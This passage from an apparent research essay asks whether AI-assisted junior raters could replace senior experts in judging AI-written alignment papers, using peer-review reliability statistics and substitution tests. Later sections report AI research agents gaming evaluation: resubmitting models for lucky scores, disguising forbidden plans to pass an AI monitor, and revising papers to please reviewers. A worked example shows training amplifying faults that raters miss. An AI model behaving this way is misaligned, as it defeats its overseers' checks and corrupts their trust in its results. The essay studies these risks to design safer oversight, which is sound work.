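| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |
| Cohen's kappa for the decision | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

About half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. Agreement was even lower on which papers were best. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for special presentation and the other picked 25, but only three were on both lists, which gives a kappa of about 0.08.

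Many of the split decisions concerned borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee members the other committee's reviews, members answered that the paper could have gone either way in 48 per cent of cases, stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent and preferred the other committee's in 7 per cent. For some papers, though, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or closely related earlier work that the other had missed. It is a mistake for a substitute to miss an incorrect proof, but not to side with either committee on a borderline paper.

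These figures may overstate disagreement among seniors, since many NeurIPS reviewers are students, although area chairs recommended the decisions. Some authors also replied only to the more favourable set of reviews. But members of ALMA's old panels, who were mostly senior astronomers, agreed barely more than chance would predict before they met. Grant review has a similar problem. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pier and colleagues (2018) of applications to the US National Institutes of Health as evidence of randomness in peer review.

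Xu and colleagues also found that the same score led to different decisions in different topics. Among ICLR 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, acceptance rates in two typical topics differed by 6 percentage points. Reviewers in one topic may score more generously, or area chairs may know something that the scores leave out. Either way, an organiser who pools scores from several topics may mistake a difference in how people use the scale for a difference in judgement, so comparing raters on the same papers is safer.

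### The ceiling on agreement

Suppose a senior's score for a paper is the sum of two parts. One is the paper's quality as seniors in general see it, T, and the other is an error, E, peculiar to that senior. If the errors are unrelated to quality and to one another, the *reliability* of a single rating is the share of its variance that comes from T:

reliability = r = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

This is also the correlation to expect between two seniors who rate the same papers. Now imagine a perfect rater, whose score is always exactly T. The covariance between T and the senior's score, T + E, is var(T), because the error is unrelated to quality. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

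correlation = var(T) / (√var(T) × √(var(T) + var(E))) = √r

With a reliability of 0.35, the ceiling is √0.35, or about 0.59. Nobody can do better, unless they share that senior's errors.

Averaging the scores of k seniors leaves T unchanged but divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore:

var(T) / (var(T) + var(E)/k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For three seniors, the reliability of the average rating is 3 × 0.35 / (1 + 2 × 0.35), or about 0.62, and the ceiling rises to √0.62, or about 0.79.

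| Seniors averaged | Reliability of the average | Highest correlation for a perfect rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

A reliability of 0.35 is realistic for a machine learning conference. In 2021, the committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 before the reviewers' discussions. If each average came from three reviewers, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.31 for one reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence get a higher figure by splitting each 2014 score into quality that all reviewers perceive, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After they remove harshness, shared quality accounts for half of the variance. They consider this consistent with the observed correlation of 0.55, but a reliability of 0.50 would make averages of three reviewers correlate at 0.75. The model may have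 overestimated shared quality, possibly because reviewers on the same committee influenced one another.

Because of the ceiling, even a good substitute's ratings may correlate only modestly with a single senior's. Suppose a junior's ratings correlate at 0.45 with those of one senior, where another senior's would be expected to correlate at only 0.35. Dividing 0.45 by the ceiling of 0.59 gives an estimated correlation of 0.76 between the junior's ratings and T. A single senior's ratings correlate with T at 0.59, so the junior would be the better guide to what seniors in general think.

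This correction fails if the junior has picked up one senior's habits. A student who rates papers exactly as their supervisor does would correlate at 1 with the supervisor but only at 0.59 with T. The comparison should therefore use seniors who did not train the junior. T also includes any mistakes seniors share, so a rater who matches T perfectly can still be wrong.

### Leaving out each senior in turn

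An organiser can check whether the substitute agrees with a panel of seniors as well as the panel's own members do, instead of setting a target for the correlation. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) developed such a test for language models in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, but the same steps work for a junior with or without AI help. The test needs at least three seniors and 50 to 100 papers that the seniors and the substitute all rate separately.

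The organiser sets one senior aside and checks, for each paper, whether the substitute's rating or that senior's is closer to the remaining seniors' ratings. Each of the two is scored by the share of papers on which they are at least as close as the other, so ties count for both. A t-test checks whether the substitute's score is higher than the senior's score minus a chosen margin. The organiser repeats this for every senior, correcting for the number of tests, and the substitute passes overall if they pass the test against at least half of the seniors.

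Suppose the junior is closer to the rest of the panel on 21 of 100 papers, the senior is closer on 25, and they tie on 54. Ties count for both, so the junior scores 75 per cent and the senior 79 per cent. The junior beats this senior with a margin of 20 percentage points (p = .01), but the result is inconclusive with a margin of 10 points (p = .19).

The choice of margin can therefore decide the outcome. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 points when the humans are experts, 15 for skilled workers and 10 for crowd workers, because replacing an expert saves more money. On their ten datasets, nearly every language model failed with margins below 5 points and passed with margins above 30. They accept other margins that researchers can justify, for instance by the harm a mistake could do. That harm is a reason to choose a margin below 20 points for AI safety research, even though the experts are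 expensive.

The test also takes a lot of seniors' time. At two hours a paper, three seniors would spend 600 hours rating 100 papers. If only one senior is available, Calderon and colleagues suggest comparing the substitute with non-experts to see which matches the senior better. An organiser could use this comparison to find out whether AI help brings juniors closer to a senior. But weak non-experts are easy to beat, so beating them wouldn't show that the assisted juniors are good enough to replace the senior.

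### Setting a margin in advance

Studies often compare two groups of raters, find no significant difference, and leave readers to conclude that the groups are equally good. But a small study will usually find no significant difference even when the true difference is large. A *non-inferiority test* avoids this problem by assuming that the substitute is worse by more than a stated margin unless the data rule that out.

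Suppose seniors catch 80 per cent of serious faults, assisted juniors catch 76 per cent, and the organiser will accept a loss of up to 10 percentage points. If each group had 100 independent chances to catch a fault, the juniors could plausibly be almost 14 points worse (the lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval), so they fail. With 400 chances each, the worst plausible loss is about 9 points, so they pass. The difference isn't statistically significant in either study, but only the larger one supports using the juniors.

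Organisers should base the margin on how much harm a loss in performance would do. If 5 per cent of 1,000 papers have a serious fault, a 10-point drop in sensitivity lets through five more faulty papers. Organisers should weigh those five papers against the senior time saved before seeing any results, because afterwards they may be tempted to choose a margin that the substitute meets. A substitute that passes should not become the standard for testing the next one. If a cheaper replacement is then allowed to be 10 points worse than the first substitute, the total loss could reach 20 points.

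The same approach works without known faults if the organiser measures agreement. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) take three human ratings of each item, replace one at random with the substitute's rating, and compare agreement within the human panel with agreement within the mixed panel. They repeat this hundreds of times on resampled items. The substitute passes if, in at least 95 per cent of the repeats, the mixed panel's disagreement is no more than 10 per cent above the human panel's. For example, if the human panel's agreement is 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect, its disagreement is 0.65. The mixed panel's disagreement can then be at most 0.715, so its agreement must be at least 0.285.

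Unlike the test by Calderon and colleagues, this one does not require the same people to rate every item, so it suits conferences, where each paper has different reviewers. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted 88 per cent of substitutes that were more accurate than the humans and fewer than 5 per cent of those that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues also checked it on a set of pictures with known labels. It accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. But classifying pictures is much easier than judging research, and the people in that check were right 94 per cent of the time.

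The allowance grows as the humans disagree more, so the test becomes too easy when they hardly agree. In the simulations, a rater who answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is above 0.2. NeurIPS decisions to accept or reject papers would meet that condition, but its choices of papers for special presentation would not.

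A substitute can also pass by agreeing with the largest group of raters. Omar and colleagues tested models on a set of conversations rated for safety. Four models passed when all the raters were pooled, but only one passed in every demographic group. Where senior researchers belong to rival schools, the organiser should repeat the test within each school, because a substitute could otherwise pass while consistently misjudging the smaller school's work.

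### Estimating a hidden right answer

The tests so far give every senior's opinion equal weight, although some seniors are probably more accurate than others. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each rater's accuracy without knowing the right answers. It uses the labels, such as "flawed" or "sound", that several raters gave to overlapping sets of papers.

The calculation starts by treating the majority label for each paper as correct. It uses those labels to estimate every rater's sensitivity and specificity, then re-estimates each paper's label, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate. It repeats these two steps with the new labels until the estimates barely change.

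Suppose 20 per cent of papers are flawed, so the odds that a given paper is flawed are 0.25. Rater A has an estimated sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent, while B and C have 60 and 80 per cent. If only A flags the paper, the odds become:

0.25 × (0.90 / 0.05) × (0.40 / 0.80) × (0.40 / 0.80) ≈ 1.1

The probability of a flaw is about 53 per cent, so A's opinion slightly outweighs the other two. The organiser can include juniors in the same calculation and compare their estimated accuracy with the seniors'.

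The basic method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose three juniors consult the same language model and one senior works alone. When the model misses a flaw, all three juniors may call the paper sound while the senior flags the problem. The calculation will treat the senior's flag as a false alarm, lower the senior's estimated accuracy, and give the senior less weight in the next cycle. It could rate the juniors as excellent because they repeat one another's mistakes. Adding more juniors who use the same model would make this worse.

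### When more than one rating is right

Estimating a hidden right answer makes sense for an incorrect proof, but a borderline paper may not have a right answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call a rating task *indeterminate* if an item can have several correct ratings, because the item or the criteria are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. They show that such indeterminacy can change which automated judge appears best.

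One remedy is to have seniors mark every rating they would accept, instead of only the one they prefer. The organiser then counts how often the substitute's rating is among those accepted. Suppose 40 of 100 papers are borderline, meaning that seniors would accept either a 3 or a 4 but prefer a 3. The other 60 are clear, with only one acceptable rating. Junior A gives all the borderline papers a 4 and rates 57 of the clear ones correctly. Junior B gives all the borderline papers a 3 and rates 45 of the clear ones correctly.

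| | Matches the seniors' preferred rating | Gives a rating that the seniors accept |
|---|---|---|
| Junior A | 57% | 97% |
| Junior B | 85% | 85% |

An organiser who collected only preferred ratings would choose B, who makes five times as many real mistakes.

However, a wide set of acceptable ratings can hide mistakes. If seniors accept anything from 2 to 5 on most papers, almost any rater will do well. A senior who missed an error in a proof may also mark "accept" as reasonable. Seniors should therefore give reasons, so that the organiser can separate differences of taste from factual claims that somebody can check.

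### Good average agreement and rare failures

Most papers are neither disastrous nor brilliant, so a substitute can agree well with seniors on average and still fail on the few papers that matter most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 papers have a fatal flaw. A senior catches 14 of them and wrongly flags 39 sound papers. A junior catches 2 and wrongly flags 10. The junior judges 97.2 per cent of the papers correctly, compared with 95.5 per cent for the senior, but misses 18 fatally flawed papers where the senior misses 6.

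A test on 100 randomly chosen papers would include about two of the flawed ones and have a 13 per cent chance of including none. The junior would probably pass because they raise fewer false alarms on sound papers.

Calderon and colleagues tested language models on rating machine-written summaries. Mistral-v3, a small model, got the highest average score on their measure of how often a model does at least as well as a human rater, even though its ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the humans' ratings. For one of the qualities, the humans gave the top mark of 5 about 89 per cent of the time, and Mistral also gave mostly 5s. It passed on that quality, but its ratings were not much use for finding the bad summaries.

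Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rare labels. This helps only if the sample contains enough of those items and the humans labelled them correctly. An organiser can also include extra flawed papers and report sensitivity and specificity separately. With 20 flawed papers in the test, the senior above would catch 14 on average and the junior 2.

### Standards that don't depend on opinion

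If senior experts choose the flawed papers for testing a substitute, the sample will contain only flaws that seniors notice. Planting known errors in papers avoids this. The seniors need testing too, because qualified specialists reviewing for medical journals have missed most planted errors.

A fair trial would randomly assign the same papers with planted faults to seniors working alone, juniors working alone and juniors with AI help. It would also include unaltered versions to check for false alarms. The organiser could then test whether the number of faults each junior group finds is within a set margin of the seniors' number. Planted faults can also correct the Dawid and Skene calculation, because it would no longer count a senior as wrong for catching a fault that three juniors missed.

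Replication can be used to test whether raters catch faults that nobody planted. Raters judge whether a paper's main result will hold up, and another team later repeats the experiment. The team should choose experiments from a random sample of all submitted papers. If it repeats only those from papers the raters passed, it can't find out how many sound papers they rejected. A replication can fail because the second team made a mistake, or succeed while repeating a flaw in the original design.

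Citations are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Cortes and Lawrence counted them seven years after the 2014 conference and found almost no correlation with reviewers' quality scores among accepted papers (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but clearly above zero (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which would have lowered their correlation, and citations also depend on fashion. Still, the result gives some reason to trust agreement with reviewers more when the substitute will screen out weak papers than when it will pick the best ones.

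## Could assisted junior raters judge open-ended alignment research?

Much of the evidence on how AI help affects non-experts comes from sandwiching experiments, which use questions with known answers. A paper by an AI research agent is harder to judge than an answer to one of these questions.

| | Typical sandwiching question | Paper by an AI research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Known answer | The researchers have an answer key | Seniors may disagree, and some claims have no test yet |
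| Length | One question, sometimes with a short story to search | Nine pages or more, plus code and logs |
| Quotations | A passage from the story often settles the question | A passage shows what the paper claims, which may be false |
| Faults | One answer, right or wrong | Many faults, some fatal and most minor |
| Author | Usually a model that has not trained on these raters' verdicts | An agent that may have revised the paper to satisfy reviewers, or trained on their ratings |

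Giving raters more time can compensate for longer material, and logs that the agent cannot edit can partly replace checkable quotations. The debate results may therefore apply to questions such as whether a paper reports all its runs. They are less informative about whether the experiment was worth running, because a rater cannot settle that by checking a passage.

When research contains both minor and serious faults, a rater has to find the serious ones, because finding nine minor faults is of little use if the rater misses the one that ruins the conclusion. The earlier results are even less reliable if the author has learned what raters reward, because the mistakes that remain are the ones raters miss.

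### Is judging research easier than doing it?

If judging research is much easier than doing it, a junior might be able to judge work that only a senior could produce. Leike (2023) argues that it is easier in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment work at OpenAI. He gives the examples of spectators who can tell who is winning a match they couldn't play in, and people who can choose a smartphone they couldn't build. He hopes that people with AI help could identify research that has no flaws they would recognise if someone pointed them out. He adds that if judging were no easier than doing, researchers could hardly convince colleagues of good ideas, because the colleagues would have to come up with the same ideas themselves.

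But those colleagues already have most of the relevant skill. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike describes a small experiment in which people who couldn't code looked for problems in code with AI help. They "didn't even know how to ask the right questions". A junior alignment researcher knows much more about alignment than those people knew about coding, but the experiment suggests that AI help is of little use below some level of knowledge.

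John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that a buyer who lacks a skill cannot tell good work from bad. An expert can hide problems in work that looks right, or can honestly misunderstand what the buyer needs. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* summarises the concerns of Wentworth and Eliezer Yudkowsky as "garbage-in, garbage-out", meaning that people who don't know how to make powerful AI safe will train it on their own bad judgements. It concedes that grading research is easier than producing it, but says the difference may be small.

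Wentworth's argument does not hold as a general rule, since people who know nothing about plumbing hire plumbers successfully. They can see whether the tap still leaks. The argument is more convincing when the buyer has no such test.

Suppose an agent claims that its training method makes a model less deceptive. A junior who couldn't have invented the method can still run the trained model on new tests and see whether it lies less, so Leike's argument holds up well. Wentworth's objection then applies to the choice of tests. Chen and colleagues found that methods tuned on a single benchmark did not generalise, so a junior who accepted one improved score could have passed a useless method. Someone has to know that one benchmark isn't enough, but a senior can teach a junior that quickly.

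In 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano debated whether AI will improve steadily or in a sudden leap. *Training AI to do alignment research* uses their debate to show how reasonable points can leave listeners unsure who is right. An AI might notice that one side had used a word in two senses, and a junior rater could confirm it. But that side's conclusion might still be true, and correcting every such slip could leave two cleaner arguments for opposite conclusions. Wentworth's argument is more convincing here, but it isn't a reason to prefer senior raters, because Yudkowsky and Christiano were among the most senior people in the field and they disagreed.

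Carlsmith is most optimistic about automating research that people can check through experiments or formal methods, and hopes to use much of it to help automate conceptual work safely. In his division, the deception method is empirical work and the debate about sudden leaps is conceptual, but many papers contain both kinds. A reader of his essay described looking up how quickly the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and finding very different numbers. Choosing between such numbers requires thinking about what each experiment measured. Similarly, a lower deception score means little until someone has argued that the test measures deception and that the result should hold for a more capable model.

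Leike has since reported, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), that his colleagues at Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which are the hardest to judge, although much of their research on AI-assisted supervision in 2025 focused on them. He still expects people to be able to follow the work of an automated researcher that is about as good as a human, because alignment is "our domain of expertise after all". That is a much stronger reason to trust experienced alignment researchers as raters than to trust newcomers.

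### Two AI-written papers that experts rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents research questions with no score to aim at. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other asked for a way to detect changes in the data given to a model for analysing tables. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question, and one of the original paper's authors then reviewed its work like a conference submission.

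The agents completed all the engineering, and both reviewers found their early hypotheses sensible. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa of the UK's AI Security Institute, who reviewed the paper on personas, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and said the agent seemed to have hand-picked the traits it studied. In the other paper, the agent tried a few ways of detecting a change, failed, and concluded that nothing inside the model could help. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also complained that the writing made the important points hard to find.

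A careful junior would probably have noticed several of these problems. Both papers broke the nine-page limit, and the one on personas had no figures in its main text, while the original authors' paper had 15. A junior could also see that a few failed attempts don't prove a method impossible. But a junior would have to know or find the earlier studies to object, as Nguyen did, that the agent had mostly repeated them. Africa questioned why the agent's way of representing traits mattered, since it did no better than the alternative in a fair comparison. To raise that objection, a junior would have to understand what the comparison was for.

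AI help would have filled some of the gaps. The agents had another copy of the model and outside AI tools review their drafts, and these reviews raised many of the experts' objections, including the hand-picked traits and the unjustified conclusion. However, they listed the most damaging faults beside many minor ones. The agents' own reviews mostly said "weak reject", while the experts were certain the papers should be rejected. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. A junior with these reviews would have had most of the right criticisms, but would still have had to work out which were fatal and which reviewer to believe.

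The agents' revisions made this harder. When a review criticised the basic design, they narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of trying a new approach. Africa observed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". A junior rater checking for false claims would find fewer in each draft and might think the paper was improving.

Inexperience could also cause a rater to miss a good result. The agent working on personas found that training a model on only the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more broadly. This was potentially interesting because narrow training on harmful answers can make a model misbehave in other areas too. A junior rater who didn't know that would have had no reason to find the result surprising.

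Both papers were poor, so a rater who rejected everything would have agreed with both experts. The study therefore can't show whether the AI reviewers could tell good research from bad. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, although a rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol produced many of the same failures. Kirgis and colleagues also mention Agent Laboratory, a 2025 system. Volunteer PhD researchers assessed the research it produced. Ratings like these would be evidence about substitution if seniors had rated the same work and the two sets of ratings could be compared.

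### Benchmarks in place of raters

Chen and colleagues avoided most of this judging by choosing problems with measurable outcomes. For each fault in a model, their agents tried to improve the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if any one benchmark did not improve. The improvements mostly persisted when the researchers tested leading methods on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on larger models, and with Petri, a tool that stages conversations to provoke bad behaviour.

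People had to choose the faults, check that the benchmarks measured them, and set the rules, but they didn't have to decide whether each method was a good idea. As with a medical checklist, seniors can do this setup work once and use the result many times. That doesn't help with a danger nobody has recognised yet, because there is no benchmark for it. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which announced the study, still calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

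Juniors could do some of the remaining checks. Before training a model, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper, and AI monitors checked that the code matched the description and used no forbidden data. A junior who can read code could audit a sample of those checks.

The study also tested whether experienced researchers helped by setting the direction. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. This is some evidence that senior guidance adds little when progress is easy to measure. But both sets of agents had read the same literature, and the researchers averaged only 2.5 years in AI safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these researchers may not represent the strongest people in the field.

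### When ratings become a training reward

Agents can look for weaknesses in a reviewer even when nobody has trained them to. In 26 of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues detected, the agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI monitor that approved proposals. None of those eight produced a top-three method. If one had worked and training had rewarded it, the agent would have become more likely to try it again.

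A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that optimising for strategies that look promising to a human reviewer also encourages ones that fool the reviewer. On this view, evaluating research stops being easier than doing it once the author is trying to satisfy the reviewer. Leike raises the same problem in his talk and considers knowing when to trust the AI one of the core difficulties.

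A rater with high average accuracy can still be a dangerous source of rewards. Suppose an agent writes 100 papers, of which 10 are sound, 85 have faults the rater always catches, and 5 have a fault the rater never notices, such as unreported failed runs. The rater is right about 95 papers, but 5 of the 15 that pass are flawed.

Now suppose that each round of training makes a type of paper more common in proportion to its rating. Sound papers get 9 out of 10, those with the hidden fault get 10 because their results look cleaner, and the rest get 2. Each round multiplies the ratio of hidden-fault papers to sound ones by 10/9. After 20 rounds the ratio is:

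(5 / 10) × (10 / 9)²⁰ ≈ 4.1

About 80 per cent of the papers now have the hidden fault, and those with obvious faults have almost disappeared. The rater's accuracy has fallen from 95 to about 20 per cent, although the rater judges exactly as before. If the hidden fault had earned no extra points, the share of flawed papers would have settled at a third. Real training is less regular, but the example shows why an organiser needs to know which faults the rater misses and how papers with those faults score.

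Selecting for a high rating can raise the rating without reliably improving the work. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues had the agents keep only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above those of the human ideas. But in the Petri conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on flattery.

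One protection is to keep some raters' scores out of training. In Filan's interview, Leike distinguishes training methods from validation methods, which are an independent check because nobody trains the model to pass them. Juniors could supply the rewards while seniors rate a random sample of papers after each round, and the organiser could stop training if the two groups' ratings began to diverge. But if the organiser keeps adjusting the training until the seniors approve, their approval is no longer an independent check.

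This protection also fails if juniors and seniors share a blind spot. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish between failing to find a way to align a system and wrongly believing that one has succeeded. In the first case, people at least know that they have failed. An agent trained to satisfy both groups of raters could lead people to believe wrongly that they have succeeded.

### The missing experiment

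An organiser could run the planted-fault trial described earlier with alignment papers. It would need 20 senior experts, 20 junior alignment researchers, and perhaps 20 technically trained people from outside the field, whose results would show how much background the task requires. An AI reviewer would also judge every paper without a human rater. The organiser should run the trial separately for empirical and conceptual research, because a good average across both could hide failure on one.

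Each rater would read 20 AI-written papers. The papers should range from poor to excellent, so that a rater can't do well by rejecting everything. Half would contain one serious planted fault, and some of these faults should be omissions. In an empirical paper, the fault might be a missing control or an experiment that tests a weaker claim than the conclusion. In a conceptual paper, it might be an unstated assumption that a model behaves the same way when nobody is watching.

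Leike proposes a similar design, in which raters see either an original answer or a deliberately flawed version. An audience member warned that raters might learn to spot the alteration instead of the fault. A model should therefore make harmless changes to the unflawed papers too. Leike would use a model as capable as the AI assistant to plant the faults, so that the assistant could in principle recognise them. Using a different model of similar ability would make the assistant less likely to be just recognising its own style.

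The reference standard would be the planted faults that a panel of seniors, none of them raters, has confirmed are real and serious. The panel would know where to look, so confirming the faults should be much easier than finding them. If the panel can't agree about a fault, the organiser should drop it and report how many were dropped. If that number is large for conceptual papers, as it might be, the trial could not show how well either juniors or seniors judge such work.

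A test of whether raters can tell which papers are worth publishing should include some papers that answer questions from unpublished human research, as in the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The researchers who did that work can then grade those papers.

Raters would give a verdict and name the paper's most serious fault, then read an AI critique and revise their answers. This design measures each rater with and without help on the same paper, but not how they would judge a paper if they read the critique first.

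The trial should also include papers revised to get past the raters. An agent would receive further papers with planted faults and revise each one ten times to raise its score from an AI reviewer, without repairing the fault. Each rater would then read 20 of the revised papers, again mixed with unflawed ones. If the detection rate fell much more for the assisted juniors than for the seniors, the juniors' ratings would be unsafe as a training reward, even if they had done well on the ordinary papers.

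Suppose the organiser will accept assisted juniors catching planted faults at a rate up to 10 percentage points below that of seniors. With 20 raters in each group and 10 flawed papers per rater, each group has 200 chances to name a planted fault. If the seniors name 140, the assisted juniors would need at least 136 to show that their loss is within the margin. A score of 104 or lower would be clear evidence against substitution, because even the favourable end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval would put the loss above 10 points. A score from 105 to 135 would be inconclusive. These figures treat every reading as independent, so a real trial would need more raters or papers. The juniors should also meet a limit on how many unflawed papers they reject. If the AI reviewer alone did as well as the assisted juniors, that would be a reason to leave out the juniors, but not a reason to keep the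 seniors.

At three hours a paper, the seniors would spend 1,200 hours on the ordinary papers and 1,200 on the revised ones for each of the two kinds of research, or 4,800 hours in all. That is a lot of time for a small field, but about a tenth of the 50,000 hours of expert rating that training a single model could take.
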